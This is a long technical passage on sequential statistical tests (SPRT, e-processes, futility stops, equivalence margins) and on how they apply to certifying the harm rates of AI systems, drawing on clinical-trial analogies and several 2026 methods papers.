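Fischer and Ramdas also found a way to recover some of the evidence lost to overshoot. A gambler who needs 20 to win gains nothing by finishing with 35, so they cap her winnings at 20. The cap makes her bets slightly worse than fair, so they raise the payouts until the bets are fair again. The resulting test never stops later than the original and may stop earlier. With both boundaries, it needed fewer trials than Wald's approximate version in all their simulations, while keeping both error guarantees.

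The reciprocal of an e-process is not usually an e-process itself. Take the reject-only test in which 1% was the highest safe rate, and suppose that the gambler puts half her money on a true rate of 2% and half on 10%. On the first trial, a harmful outcome multiplies her total wealth by 6, and a clean one by about 0.949. The reciprocals are 1/6 and 1.053. If the true rate is 2%, the average reciprocal after one trial is

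0.02 × 0.167 + 0.98 × 1.053 ≈ 1.035.

The reciprocal grows by 3.5% on average although the system is twice as harmful as the policy allows. It is therefore not valid evidence against "unsafe", because such evidence must not grow on average when "unsafe" is true. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) gives the general rule that a test can average over several alternatives and remain valid, but averaging over several versions of the null breaks the guarantee. Inverting the ratio makes the unsafe rates the null, so averaging over them breaks the guarantee.

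Most modern e-processes average over alternatives or learn their bets from the data. This makes them more flexible, but they lose the SPRT's lower boundary. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) criticises stopping rules based on e-processes for not showing when evidence for the null has been found.

A designer can restore the lower boundary by building a separate e-process for it. *Likelihood-Ratio E-Value Monitoring for Benchmark-Based Decisions in Early-Phase Oncology Trials* (2026) does this for trials of cancer drugs. One e-process measures evidence against the hypothesis that the response rate is too low to be of interest, and has a threshold of 1/α. The other measures evidence against the hypothesis that the drug reaches its target response rate, and has a threshold of 1/β. The probability of abandoning a drug that reaches the target is then at most β. A safety evaluation would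 similarly use one e-process to test "safe" and another to test "unsafe", each valid under its own null hypothesis, whereas the SPRT uses a single likelihood ratio for both boundaries.

### The indifference zone

Between 0.5% and 1%, the SPRT gives no guarantee about its verdict. This range is called the *indifference zone* because the evaluator in effect accepts either verdict for a system that falls within it. Developers and the public may care a great deal which verdict the system receives, so the placement of the zone matters.

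In the example, the whole zone lies below the tolerated rate. The limit on false certification therefore covers every unsafe system, because systems with rates above 1% are even less likely to reach the lower boundary. However, the test often rejects systems that meet the policy by a small margin. It would declare a system with a harm rate of 0.9%, which the policy counts as safe, "unsafe" about seven times in eight. Crossing the upper boundary is evidence only against a rate of 0.5% or less. An evaluator who publishes the verdict should say so, or readers will conclude that she has shown the rate to be above 1%.

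If the purpose is to certify, the upper end of the zone has to be the tolerated rate. She could be fairer to developers by centring the zone on 1%, with 0.7% as the safe rate and 1.4% as the unsafe one. But the 5% limit on false certification would then not apply to a system with a rate of 1.1%, which is unsafe by policy.

The SPRT also takes longest inside the zone. At a harm rate of 0.72%, the logarithm of the ratio has no tendency to rise or fall, because the increases from harmful outcomes balance the decreases from clean ones. It reaches a boundary only through chance variation, which takes about 2,700 trials on average. Wald proved that the test always ends, but no fixed number of trials is guaranteed to be enough.

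With stricter error limits, the SPRT can need more trials on average than a fixed test. If both limits are 0.1% and the true rate is 0.72%, the SPRT takes about 13,700 trials on average by Wald's approximation, while a fixed test takes about 11,000. This is consistent with the theorem of Wald and Wolfowitz, which guarantees that the SPRT has the shortest average only at the two rates the evaluator named.

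Narrowing the zone makes the test fairer to systems near the limit but much more expensive. The table keeps the unsafe rate at 1% and both errors at 5%, and varies the safe rate. The averages use Wald's approximation:

| Safe rate | Clean trials needed with no harm | Average trials at the safe rate | Rate above which the ratio tends towards "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 326 | 390 | 0.39% |
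| 0.5% | 585 | 1,710 | 0.72% |
| 0.9% | 2,917 | 50,700 | 0.95% |

Even a system that never causes harm needs nine times as many trials with a safe rate of 0.9% as with 0.1%. A clean trial is only slightly more likely at 0.9% than at 1%, so it barely changes the ratio. An evaluator who expects an excellent system can save trials by choosing a low safe rate, but a system at half the tolerated rate will then tend to fail. She must choose the safe rate before testing, because the ratio is no longer a fair bet if she picks the rate to suit the results.

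### When the budget runs out first

An evaluator with a budget of 500 trials can use the SPRT in the example to reject a system but not to certify one, because even a perfect record takes 585 trials to reach the lower boundary. With 1,000 trials, certification is possible, but a system with a harm rate of 0.5% passes within the budget only about 22% of the time. Most of the other evaluations end with the ratio still between the boundaries.

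Stopping a test at a preset maximum number of trials is called *truncation*. Both error guarantees still hold if the evaluator reports "no verdict" when the test has reached neither boundary, because a shorter test has fewer chances to cross the wrong one. The guarantees can fail if the evaluator treats "no verdict" as a verdict. For example, a system with a harm rate of exactly 1% is still undecided after 1,000 trials in more than half of evaluations. If undecided systems are released, the false certification rate for such a system rises above 50%, even though the test was designed to limit it to 5%.

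If a decision is required by trial 1,000, the designer has to build it into the test and calculate its error rates before testing begins. The simplest way is to use a fixed test, which makes its only decision at the end. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) shows that an evaluator can turn any valid fixed test into an anytime-valid one that gives the same verdict at the planned end.

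Their construction tracks the probability that the fixed test will reject, given the results so far and assuming that the null is true. The earlier test of 50 trials rejects "safe" if three or more are harmful. At a harm rate of 1%, the probability of rejection is 1.4% before the first trial. If two of the first ten trials are harmful, one more among the remaining 40 is enough to reject, and the probability rises to 33%. A third harmful outcome raises it to 100%, and the evaluator can stop. If the first 48 trials are all harmless, the probability is zero, and she can also stop.

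When the null is true, the running probability stays level on average, like the wealth of a gambler with fair odds, so it is valid at any stopping time. If the money runs out early, when the probability stands at 33%, a second team can start a new test with a significance level of 33%, and the combined procedure still keeps the original error limit.

The gain in power can be large. Koning and van Meer consider 100 normally distributed measurements whose true mean is 0.3 standard deviations above zero. An ordinary test and their sequential version of it both detect the difference 91% of the time. A reject-only test based on the likelihood ratio detects it only 79% of the time by the hundredth measurement, even when the test uses the true mean. If the mean has to be estimated as the measurements come in, the figure falls to 47%.

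"Free" refers to power at the planned end, and the test may not finish early. The fixed test with "unsafe" as the null certifies a system with at most 22 harmful outcomes in 3,140 trials. If no harmful outcomes occur, certification becomes certain only after 3,118 trials, when even 22 harmful outcomes in a row could not change the verdict. The SPRT would have stopped at 585. The evaluator can stop the fixed test sooner with *stochastic curtailment*, a method from 1982 that Koning and van Meer discuss, which ends the test as soon as the running probability exceeds some value γ. This raises the error limit from α to α/γ. With γ at 95%, the limit on false certification rises from 5% to 5.3%, and a system with no harmful outcomes passes after about 1,570 trials.

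A fixed maximum suits an evaluator who will use most of her budget anyway and wants the best chance of a verdict by the end. The SPRT is better if she expects a clear result and each trial is expensive. Koning and van Meer do not recommend their sequential versions of classical tests for everyone, partly because these tests often reach zero at the planned end, and no further data can then produce a rejection.

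### Abstaining from a verdict on robots

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for comparing two robot control policies when only a few trials are possible. These policies are programs that learn from human demonstrations how to move a robot. Someone has to reset the scene after every trial, so researchers often manage only 10 to 60 per policy. The null hypothesis is that the new policy succeeds no more often than the old one.

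The STEP method lets the evaluator choose a maximum number of trials in advance. At each step she can reject the null, accept it or continue. Accepting the null means rejecting the opposite null, that the old policy succeeds no more often than the new one, so acceptance has its own 5% error limit. If she reaches the maximum without crossing either boundary, the outcome is "fail to decide".

Before testing, a computer finds the boundaries by working through every possible pair of success counts, one step at a time. It calculates how likely each pair is if the policies are equally good, the case in which a false rejection is most likely, and does this for many success rates. It then assigns as many pairs as possible to rejection without exceeding the share of the error limit available by that step. STEP divides the error limit equally among the steps, so with a maximum of 500 trials, each step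 adds 1/500 of the limit to the available share. During testing, the evaluator only has to look up the current counts.

In one experiment, a robot with two arms folded a towel. An early version of the policy succeeded in 56% of 50 attempts and a later version in 92%. STEP would have reached its verdict after 21 attempts with each version when its maximum was 200, and after 23 when its maximum was 500. Raising the maximum thus added few attempts when the difference was large.

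The robot results were inconclusive when the differences were smaller. Two openly available models, Octo and OpenVLA, put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 attempts, respectively. Neither STEP nor the other sequential methods showed which was better. Snyder and colleagues warn against treating this result as accepting the null hypothesis. They estimate that the evaluator would need up to about 500 trials if the true success rates matched the observed ones.

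One of the simulated tasks used to test STEP resembles a safety evaluation because the outcome of interest was rare. One policy never stacked a cube in 500 attempts, and the other succeeded in 3% of attempts. STEP detected the difference after 199 attempts per policy. An anytime-valid test with no maximum number of attempts needed 329, and an older method with a maximum needed 403. An SPRT given the success rates in advance needed 135. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed a total of 351 attempts per policy, compared with 554 and 561 for the other two tests that were not given the success rates.

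The comparison with the anytime-valid test shows how much efficiency is lost by keeping a guarantee for an unlimited number of trials when nobody intends to run that many. But STEP avoids an indifference zone only by allowing the test to end undecided. If two policies are equally good, a verdict in either direction would be an error, so the test should almost always end undecided. It can show that a new model is better or worse than an old one, but it has no boundary for concluding that they are about the same. It also requires independent trials from the same distribution, scored as success or failure.

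### Stopping for futility

Evaluators often receive results in batches and check them after each batch, as in Pocock's plan with five looks. Such *group-sequential* tests can also have a lower boundary at each look. If the results cross it, the investigator makes a *futility stop*, ending the test because rejection has become unlikely. This boundary looks like Wald's lower boundary on a graph, but it may have a very different meaning.

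The null hypothesis is again that the system is safe, meaning that its harm rate is at most 1%. The evaluator plans 100 trials and looks at the results after 50. If at most one of the 50 is harmful, she stops for futility. Otherwise she continues, and rejects the null if the total number of harmful results reaches three. A system with a harm rate of exactly 1% triggers a false alarm 4.4% of the time, which is within the 5% limit.

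This futility boundary is *binding*, because the error limit depends on her obeying it. If she ignores it and runs all 100 trials regardless of the halfway result, the false alarm rate rises to 7.9%. With a *non-binding* boundary, the designer calculates the rejection threshold as if there were no futility stop. The evaluator then needs four harmful outcomes to reject, and the false alarm rate is at most 1.8% whether or not she stops at 50. She loses some power but can continue after reaching the futility boundary, which is useful if the developer offers to pay for more trials or if a single harmful reply is alarming enough to justify it.

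*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) uses a non-binding futility rule. This rule cannot increase the probability of rejecting a true null, because only a separate rule can reject it. Stopping for futility by mistake reduces power, so if the null is that the system is safe, the test may fail to detect harm.

Under the 100-trial plan, the test stops for futility at the halfway look 74% of the time if the system's harm rate is 2%, twice the tolerated rate, and 28% of the time if it is 5%. If the evaluator ran the remaining 50 trials after such a stop, the total would reach three harms in only about 17% of cases at a rate of 2%, but in about 65% at a rate of 5%. Stopping would therefore give up little chance of proving the system unsafe at 2%, but a good chance at 5%. Even when the chance is low, it depends on her plan as much as on the system, because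 the fewer trials remain, the less likely she is to reach three harms, however harmful the system may be.

Medical researchers can use futility stops with less risk because their null hypothesis is usually that the drug does not work. If they stop for futility, the drug stays off the market and patients are no worse off. In a safety evaluation whose null is that the system is safe, a futility stop may lead to the system being released. If the null is instead that the system is unsafe, stopping for futility would mean the evaluator is unlikely to prove it safe, and the sensible default would again be to hold it back.

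The term "futility stop" covers both stops that provide evidence for a conclusion and stops that do not. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) describes stopping when an e-process falls so low that it will probably not reach its upper boundary before the trial ends. Such a stop rejects neither the null nor the alternative. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes two stronger rules. One uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true effect. It stops the trial when the whole interval lies below the smallest effect that would matter to patients. The other runs a separate e-process against the hypothesis that the effect is at least that large.

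These stronger rules stop the test when the results have ruled out a harm rate of 1% or more. Stopping then certifies that the rate is below 1%, with a limit on the probability that the certification is false. A regulator who reads that an evaluation "stopped for futility" therefore needs to know whether the stopping rule had a guarantee against missing an unsafe system, and at what harm rate.

### Stopping rules for model benchmarks

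Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, apply group-sequential tests to AI benchmarks, with Pocock's correction for repeated looks. They propose six stopping rules, which differ in what the evaluator may conclude:

| Rule | The evaluator stops when |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | the difference between two models is statistically significant |
| Equivalence | the difference falls within a margin that she set in advance |
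| Threshold crossing | a model's score is confidently above or below a set value |
| Precision | the confidence interval is narrow enough |
| Futility | a meaningful difference has become unlikely |
| Diminishing returns | more examples would add little precision |

Threshold crossing fits a release decision best because it can end the test with either verdict. Equivalence can also support acceptance, for example of the claim that a new version is at most slightly worse than the old one, but only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin. A small observed difference with a wide interval just indicates too little data. The precision and diminishing-returns rules test whether the evaluator has measured a score well, but not whether the score is good enough.

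Arviv and colleagues tried the rules on existing results for 206 models that process both images and text, using about 14,400 examples. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took a fifth of the examples, and estimating it to within 1.5 points took about half. When they compared 1,000 pairs of leading models, the rules usually saved at least 60% of the examples if the true gap was more than 2 points, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set. A fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55% of the pairs with 95% confidence, while the sequential method separated 76%.

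They also simulated a developer choosing among many versions of a model. The developer dropped any model that scored below 60 points, which eliminated 86 of the 206 models, and stopped testing the others once their scores were known to within 2 points. Testing took 30% of the full number of examples, compared with 50% when the developer did not drop weak models early.

These savings depend on three assumptions that Arviv and colleagues state: the observations are independent, the evaluator sets the number of looks in advance, and the test statistic is approximately normal. The normality assumption is reasonable for the average score on a large benchmark, where models get many answers right and many wrong, but it can fail badly for rare harms.

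Suppose an evaluator applies the precision rule to a safety test and checks the results after 100 trials. A system with a harm rate of 1% has about a 37% chance of producing no harmful outcomes in those trials. If there are none, the observed variation is zero and the usual interval has zero width, so under the rule she stops with an estimate that appears perfectly precise. The SPRT instead uses the exact probability of each outcome, and after 100 clean trials its likelihood ratio has fallen only from 1 to about 0.60. It needs another 485 clean trials to certify the system.

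## Making "unsafe" the hypothesis to be rejected

A test that can stop only to reject its null hypothesis can certify a system if that hypothesis is "unsafe", meaning that the harm rate p is at or above the tolerated rate p0. The significance level α then limits the probability of certifying an unsafe system. An inconclusive evaluation leaves the system uncertified, so the developer has a reason to supply more evidence.

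### Certifying on a clean record

In the simplest version, the evaluator fixes the number of trials n in advance and certifies the system only if none is harmful. An unsafe system gets through n independent trials without harm with a probability of at most (1 − p0)^n, so she needs

(1 − p0)^n ≤ α.

For a tolerated failure rate of 1% and an α of 5%, rejecting "unsafe" takes at least 299 trials with no failures. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 0.0495 probability of getting through 299 trials without a failure. For 298 trials the probability is 0.99^298, or 0.05004, which is just above α. Kaur gives the same figure of 299 and traces the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

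The *rule of three* is a shortcut that puts n at roughly 3/p0 when p0 is small. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p0 is close to −p0 for small rates. Equivalently, after n clean trials, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 3/n. Fifty clean trials rule out rates above about 6%, and 300 rule out rates above 1%.

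This test is hard on safe systems. A system with a harm rate of 0.5%, half of what the policy tolerates, has only a 22% chance of producing 299 clean trials. The evaluator can be more forgiving if she plans a longer test:

| Harmful outcomes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at a rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at a rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
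| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

Each row limits false certification to 5%, provided that the evaluator chose that row before testing.

### A second chance after a failure

Suppose she plans 299 trials and one of them is harmful. Knowing that a 473-trial plan would have allowed one failure, she runs another 174 trials and sees no more harm. Because she extended the test after seeing a failure, this record does not justify certifying the system, even though it satisfies a plan that would have been valid if she had chosen it in advance.

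However, a system with a harm rate of exactly 1% now has two ways to pass. It has a 4.95% chance of producing no harm in the first 299 trials. It also has a 2.6% chance of producing exactly one harmful outcome in those 299 trials and none in the next 174. The probability of false certification is therefore about 7.6%, although neither plan exceeds 5% by itself.

The extension is harmless if she plans for it. For example, she could decide in advance to certify after 350 clean trials, or after 514 trials if the only failure comes within the first 350. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes this plan just under 5% of the time. The second chance requires 51 extra trials on a clean record and 41 extra on a record with one failure.

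### Betting against "unsafe"

A planned extension allows only a set number of harmful outcomes. To allow any number, the evaluator can return to the gambler who bets against "unsafe" and certify the system when her wealth reaches 20. If she bets on a harm rate of p0/2, here 0.5%, certification takes 595 clean trials, plus about 138 more for each harmful outcome.

The fixed test with 299 trials is also a bet of this kind. If the gambler bets on a harm rate of zero, a clean trial multiplies her wealth by 1/0.99, which brings her to 20 after exactly 299 clean trials. But she has staked everything on there being no harm, so a single harmful outcome leaves her with nothing, and no number of clean trials can bring her back. She can only survive a failure by staking less, and then her wealth grows more slowly on clean trials:

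| Harm rate she bets on | Clean trials needed with no harm | Extra clean trials per harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | no recovery possible |
| 0.1% | 332 | 254 |
| 0.25% | 397 | 184 |
| 0.5% | 595 | 138 |
| 0.75% | 1,188 | 114 |

The evaluator can't bet on a rate of zero until the first failure and then claim she had bet on 0.5% all along. That would be the same mistake as the unplanned extension to 473 trials. She can, however, split her money between the two rates at the start. If she puts half on each, she certifies a system after 352 trials with no failures, or after 871 trials with one failure. This suits an evaluator who expects no failures but doesn't want a single one to end the evaluation.

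The evidence can still favor the lower harm rate after a harmful response. Kaur compares the same two rates, 1% and 0.5%, over the 520 prompts of AdvBench. A clean record is 13.7 times as probable at the lower rate. A record with one harmful response is still 6.8 times as probable at that rate, because a system with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful responses on average. Neither record would bring the gambler's wealth to 20, although 520 clean prompts are more than enough for the fixed test.

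This arithmetic treats all harmful outcomes alike. If the one failure is a working recipe for a nerve agent that anybody can reproduce, 138 clean trials do not make up for it, and the evaluator should probably have set a much lower tolerated rate for that kind of harm. The developer will often repair the fault, but the repaired system is a different system with its own harm rate, so its count of clean trials starts from zero.

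Systems close to the limit take many trials to certify, whatever the bet. If the bet is on a rate of 0.5%, a safe system with a true rate of 0.8% may never pass. Spreading the money over many rates below 1% solves that problem, as it did for the bets against "safe". But *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proves that the average time to certification must grow with the inverse square of the margin between the true rate and the limit, so halving the margin takes about four times as many trials. Even a gambler who knew the true rate would need about 14,000 trials on average at 0.8% and 57,000 at 0.9%.

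### Running the test beside its mirror image

On its own, the certifying test never declares a system unsafe. To reach either verdict early, the evaluator can run a second test on the same trials, with the null that the harm rate is at most 1%. Its gambler bets on 2%, so a harmful outcome doubles her wealth and a clean trial multiplies it by about 0.99. The evaluator stops as soon as either gambler has 20:

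| Harmful outcomes | Declare "unsafe" if they occur within | Certify if there are no more by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 595 |
| 1 | – | 734 |
| 2 | – | 872 |
| 5 | 51 trials | 1,288 |
| 10 | 397 trials | 1,981 |
| 20 | 1,090 trials | 3,367 |

If the true rate is 1.5%, the only wrong verdict is to certify the system. The evaluator does so only if the gambler who bets against "unsafe" reaches 20, and because the system is unsafe, the probability of that is at most 5%. If the true rate is 0.7%, the only wrong verdict is "unsafe", which requires the gambler who bets against "safe" to reach 20. The probability of that is also at most 5%. A system cannot be on both sides of the limit, so the evaluator can run each test at 5% instead of splitting the 5% between them.

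The two gamblers also can't both have 20 at the same moment, because the product of their wealths starts at 1 and never rises. A harmful outcome doubles one gambler's wealth and halves the other's, which leaves the product unchanged, and a clean trial lowers it slightly.

These boundaries look like those of the SPRT, but the paired tests' "unsafe" verdict is evidence against every harm rate up to 1%. The paired tests therefore fail a system with a harm rate of 0.9% at most 5% of the time, whereas the SPRT with rates of 0.5% and 1% usually fails it. They also need more frequent harm to reach an "unsafe" verdict. Ten harmful outcomes are enough if they occur within 397 trials, compared with 801 for the SPRT. However, Wald's assurance that the SPRT will end does not extend to the paired tests.

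If the harm rate is exactly 1%, both nulls are true. Each gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so at least 90% of such evaluations would go on forever. A certificate would be wrong and the verdict "unsafe" would be right, because by convention the tolerated rate itself counts as unsafe. The opposite convention would swap which verdict is right without changing either probability. In practice, the evaluator runs out of budget and reports that the rate is too close to the limit to call.

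### Reading both verdicts off one interval

The same bets work for any rate r, not just 1%. One gambler can bet on r/2 against the claim that the harm rate is at least r, and another can bet on 2r against the claim that it is at most r. After each trial, the rates that neither gambler has rejected form an interval, and these successive intervals make up a confidence sequence. The evaluator certifies the system when the whole interval lies below p0 and declares it unsafe when the whole interval lies above p0.

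| Results so far | Harm rates not yet rejected | Verdict for a tolerated rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 harmful in 300 | 0 to 2.0% | none yet |
| 3 harmful in 500 | 0 to 2.0% | none yet |
| 0 harmful in 595 | 0 to just under 1% | certified |
| 10 harmful in 397 | just over 1% to 4.9% | unsafe |

After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6/n, twice the 3/n from the rule of three. The bound is looser because it stays valid whenever testers check the results and even if some trials fail.

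With a 5% error limit on each side, the probability that every interval contains the true rate is at least 90%. To publish a 95% confidence sequence, evaluators have to lower the limit to 2.5% on each side, which raises the required wealth from 20 to 40 and the number of clean trials needed for certification from 595 to 733.

An interval is more useful than a verdict to other readers, who may tolerate different rates of harm. A regulator who tolerates 3% can see that 3 harmful outcomes in 500 trials are enough to meet her limit, while one who tolerates 0.5% can see that 595 clean trials are not enough to meet his. Both can rely on the same error limit, because any verdict read from an interval that contains the true rate is correct. Even an undecided evaluation shows which rates are still possible.

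*CELEUS* (2026) builds confidence sequences for language models in this way, using e-processes to bound a model's average loss over the population of inputs. The evaluator obtains correct answers or human judgements only for selected examples. Easily computed surrogate scores, fixed in advance, help make up for the missing answers and judgements.

### Margins for "no worse" and "no different"

Many safety claims are comparative. A new drug should not cause more heart attacks than the alternatives, and a new model should not help a would-be poisoner more than a search engine. No finite trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal, so the investigator must choose a *margin*, the largest difference she would accept. In a *non-inferiority test*, the null hypothesis is that the new option is worse by at least the margin. Rejecting the null certifies that any added harm is smaller than the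 margin.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once applied a rule of this kind to every new diabetes drug. In December 2008, after concern about the cardiovascular risks of some of these drugs, it issued guidance asking developers to show that a new drug would not raise the risk unacceptably (Federal Register, 2020). The measure was a risk ratio, which is the rate of events such as heart attacks and strokes on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. According to questions the FDA later put to an advisory committee, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio had to be below 1.8 for approval and below 1.3 to avoid a further trial. If it fell between the two, the drug could go on sale while that trial tested whether it met the stricter limit.

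A conventional test for a difference in risk would have been much easier to pass. Suppose a small trial records 20 cardiovascular events, ten in each of two equal groups. The conventional test would find no significant difference, but the confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.4 to 2.4. The drug fails under the 2008 rule because that interval includes a doubling of the risk.

The choice of margin largely determined how many events a trial needed. By the standard formula, if a drug makes no difference, a trial with two equal groups needs about 122 events for a 90% chance of excluding a ratio of 1.8, and about 611 for the same chance of excluding 1.3. The staged rule therefore made commercial sense, because the developer could start selling after the smaller trial and pay for most of the evidence later. It also meant that patients could be taking a drug while an increase in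 risk of 50% or more was still possible.

In March 2020 the agency withdrew the guidance and proposed a replacement. None of the trials it had reviewed by then had found an increased risk of ischaemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow), and some had found a reduced risk. According to AJMC, a medical news outlet, the new draft no longer recommends that all developers "uniformly rule out a specific degree of risk". In its Federal Register notice, the agency instead asked for comments on how many patients should take a drug before approval, for how long, and how many of them should have other illnesses.

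The agency relaxed the burden of proof for future drugs because of how earlier ones had performed. That may be a sensible use of experience, but it isn't evidence about the next drug, which could work by a different mechanism. AI regulators would be tempted to do the same after several models in a row had passed.

An *equivalence test* has a margin on each side. The usual method, *two one-sided tests* (TOST), separately tests the nulls "higher by at least the margin" and "lower by at least the margin", and supports a claim of equivalence only if both are rejected. If the two options differ by at least the margin, one of these nulls is true, so the probability of a false claim is at most α. In the paired tests for "safe" and "unsafe", by contrast, either rejection is enough for a verdict.

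Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call for equivalence tests in studies of *uplift*, meaning how much a model increases people's ability to do harm. Such a study gives some participants ordinary tools like a search engine, gives others the model as well, and compares their results on a safe stand-in for the dangerous task. The uplift ratio U is performance with the model divided by performance without it. When a study finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to also show that the difference lies within bounds set in advance.

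For example, suppose that 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 8 of 50 succeed with it. The ratio is 1.6, which is far from statistically significant. The 90% confidence interval, which corresponds to two tests at 5%, runs from about 0.7 to 3.9, so the study rules out a fivefold uplift but not a threefold one. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern. By that standard, a model that tripled the number of capable attackers would count as safe, so the choice of bound needs at least as much justification as the statistics.

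They also ask for studies large enough to have 95% power against the smallest worrying effect, a fivefold uplift. If a study achieves this, a non-significant result is already evidence against that effect, because a model with a fivefold uplift would produce such a result at most 5% of the time. But the power calculation depends on guesses made beforehand, such as how many participants will succeed without help. An equivalence test uses the success rates observed in the study, so it is a safer basis for a claim.

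Only the upper bound matters for safety, and a non-inferiority test is enough to check it, because nobody would withhold a model for making attackers less capable. Ratios are also a problem when no one succeeds without the model, because U is then infinite even if only one person succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model may give people a wholly new capability, but in a small study it may be due to chance. If none of 50 unaided participants succeeds, their true success rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three.

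### What exactly receives the certificate

Several methods published in 2026 use an "unsafe" null for AI systems, but they certify very different things. The narrowest certify a single output. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) considers programs in which a model repeatedly drafts an answer and an automatic checker scores each draft, so a wrong answer has many chances to score well by luck. The null is that the system cannot solve the task at hand. If an e-process against this null reaches 1/α, the system releases its current answer, and otherwise it abstains.

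The evidence comes from comparing each score with a pool of earlier wrong answers that scored highly. Cho and Sun tested the method on Python programming tasks, with 30 tests visible to the checker and 70 hidden ones to establish whether a program was correct. Of the 170 failures in their pool, 24 had passed all 30 visible tests. A perfect score was therefore only weak evidence, with a p-value of 0.146. No single score could justify release at a 10% limit, but several perfect scores in a row could. On one task, the first draft was wrong, and the method released a correct program at the seventh attempt.

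There were 30 tasks on which none of the model's ten attempts was correct. With α at 10%, the method released nothing on any of them. A rule that released an answer once the model seemed confident did so on 77% of them, and one that waited for stable scores did so on 23%. On the 148 tasks that the model solved at least once, Cho and Sun's method released an answer 77% of the time. (Zero false releases in 30 are compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, so the experiment only just supports the limit.)

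Their guarantee holds only if wrong answers in use don't tend to score higher than the wrong answers in the pool, and a new kind of task could break this condition without anyone noticing. Rejecting the null shows that the system can solve the task, but not that the released answer is correct. With α at 5%, one of the 110 programs released on solvable tasks failed the hidden tests.

Certifying outputs one at a time gives little information about total harm. If a service receives 10,000 unsolvable tasks a day, a 5% limit on false releases still permits 500 of them a day. Monitors such as *E-valuator*, which *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes, offer less protection against bad outputs because they limit only false alarms.

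Khosravi and Huo certify a rule for deciding which outputs to release. In their example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of the answers released by its medical assistant to fail an automatic check of doses, contraindications and citations. The assistant answers each question five times, and the share of answers that agree serves as a confidence score. For each of 15 confidence thresholds, an e-process tests the null hypothesis that answers scoring above the threshold fail the check too often. The hospital uses the lowest threshold whose null hypothesis has been rejected, and releases nothing if none has.

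Their gambler adjusts her stake to the results so far, up to a maximum at which a failed answer halves her wealth. Betting the maximum is the same as betting that the true failure rate is half the tolerated rate. Because there are 15 thresholds and the overall error limit is 5%, a threshold at first passes only when the wealth for it reaches about 490, instead of the 20 that a single threshold would need. That takes at least 239 answers, even if none fail.

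The certificate covers the threshold, not the model. In Khosravi and Huo's experiments, the specialised models failed the check on 5% to 34% of all answers. A model that fails a third of the time can still operate under a valid certificate if the hospital releases only its most confident answers. The guarantee no longer holds if someone removes the filter or uses the model elsewhere. As Khosravi and Huo say, the certificate also covers only what the check can detect. It has to lapse if updates make the model worse.

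Before a release, developers choose among many settings, such as how strict to make a safety filter. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) assign each setting the null hypothesis that its average risk exceeds the tolerated level. The settings whose nulls the test rejects form a certified set. With probability at least 95%, say, every setting in this set is safe, so the developer may pick the most useful one without weakening the guarantee.

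The error limit has to cover all the settings together. If a developer tries 20 settings that each have a harm rate of exactly 1%, and runs 299 trials on each, the probability that at least one passes is about 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the limit by the number of settings, so each has to pass at 0.25%, which takes 597 clean trials. The developer can instead fix an order in advance, perhaps from the strictest filter to the loosest, and test each setting at the full 5% until one fails. Each setting then needs only 299 clean trials, because a false certification can happen only if the first unsafe setting in the sequence passes. However, if an unsafe setting fails early, testing stops before it reaches any safe settings later in the order.

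A developer who keeps repairing a model and resubmitting it creates the same problem, except that nobody knows how many versions there will be. Khosravi and Huo handle repeated updates by giving each successive period a smaller share of the error limit, so that the shares never add up to more than that limit. If their formula were applied to resubmissions with a tolerated rate of 1%, the first version would need 348 clean trials, the second 486 and the third 567.

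Farzaneh and Simeone also warn about nulls that only resemble "unsafe". One recent e-value tests the null that a given setting has the lowest risk. Rejecting that null shows that some other setting is better, which helps a developer discard candidates. But it gives no upper bound on the risk of the remaining settings, which may all be dangerous.

A release decision requires a certificate for the whole model. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests the null hypothesis that a model's failure rate over a stated distribution of prompts is at or above the tolerated level. The test has a fixed number of trials. It uses an automated judge because human labels are too expensive to collect in large numbers, and its main contribution is to allow for the judge's mistakes. The evaluator uses a small set of human-labelled answers to estimate how often the judge flags bad answers and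 how often it wrongly flags good ones. The evaluator then calculates how many flags a model exactly at the tolerated rate would receive, and lowers the passing threshold to allow for uncertainty in those estimates.

That allowance can make a safe model much harder to certify when the tolerated rate is low. Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, and the evaluator estimated the 5% from 900 human-labelled answers. The judge would flag 5.85% of answers from a model with a harm rate of 1%, and 5% from a harmless model. With 10,000 judged answers, the method of Feng and colleagues sets the passing threshold at about 4.6%, so even a harmless model would usually fail. Without the judge, a person could have certified the harmless model by reading 299 of its answers and finding no harm.

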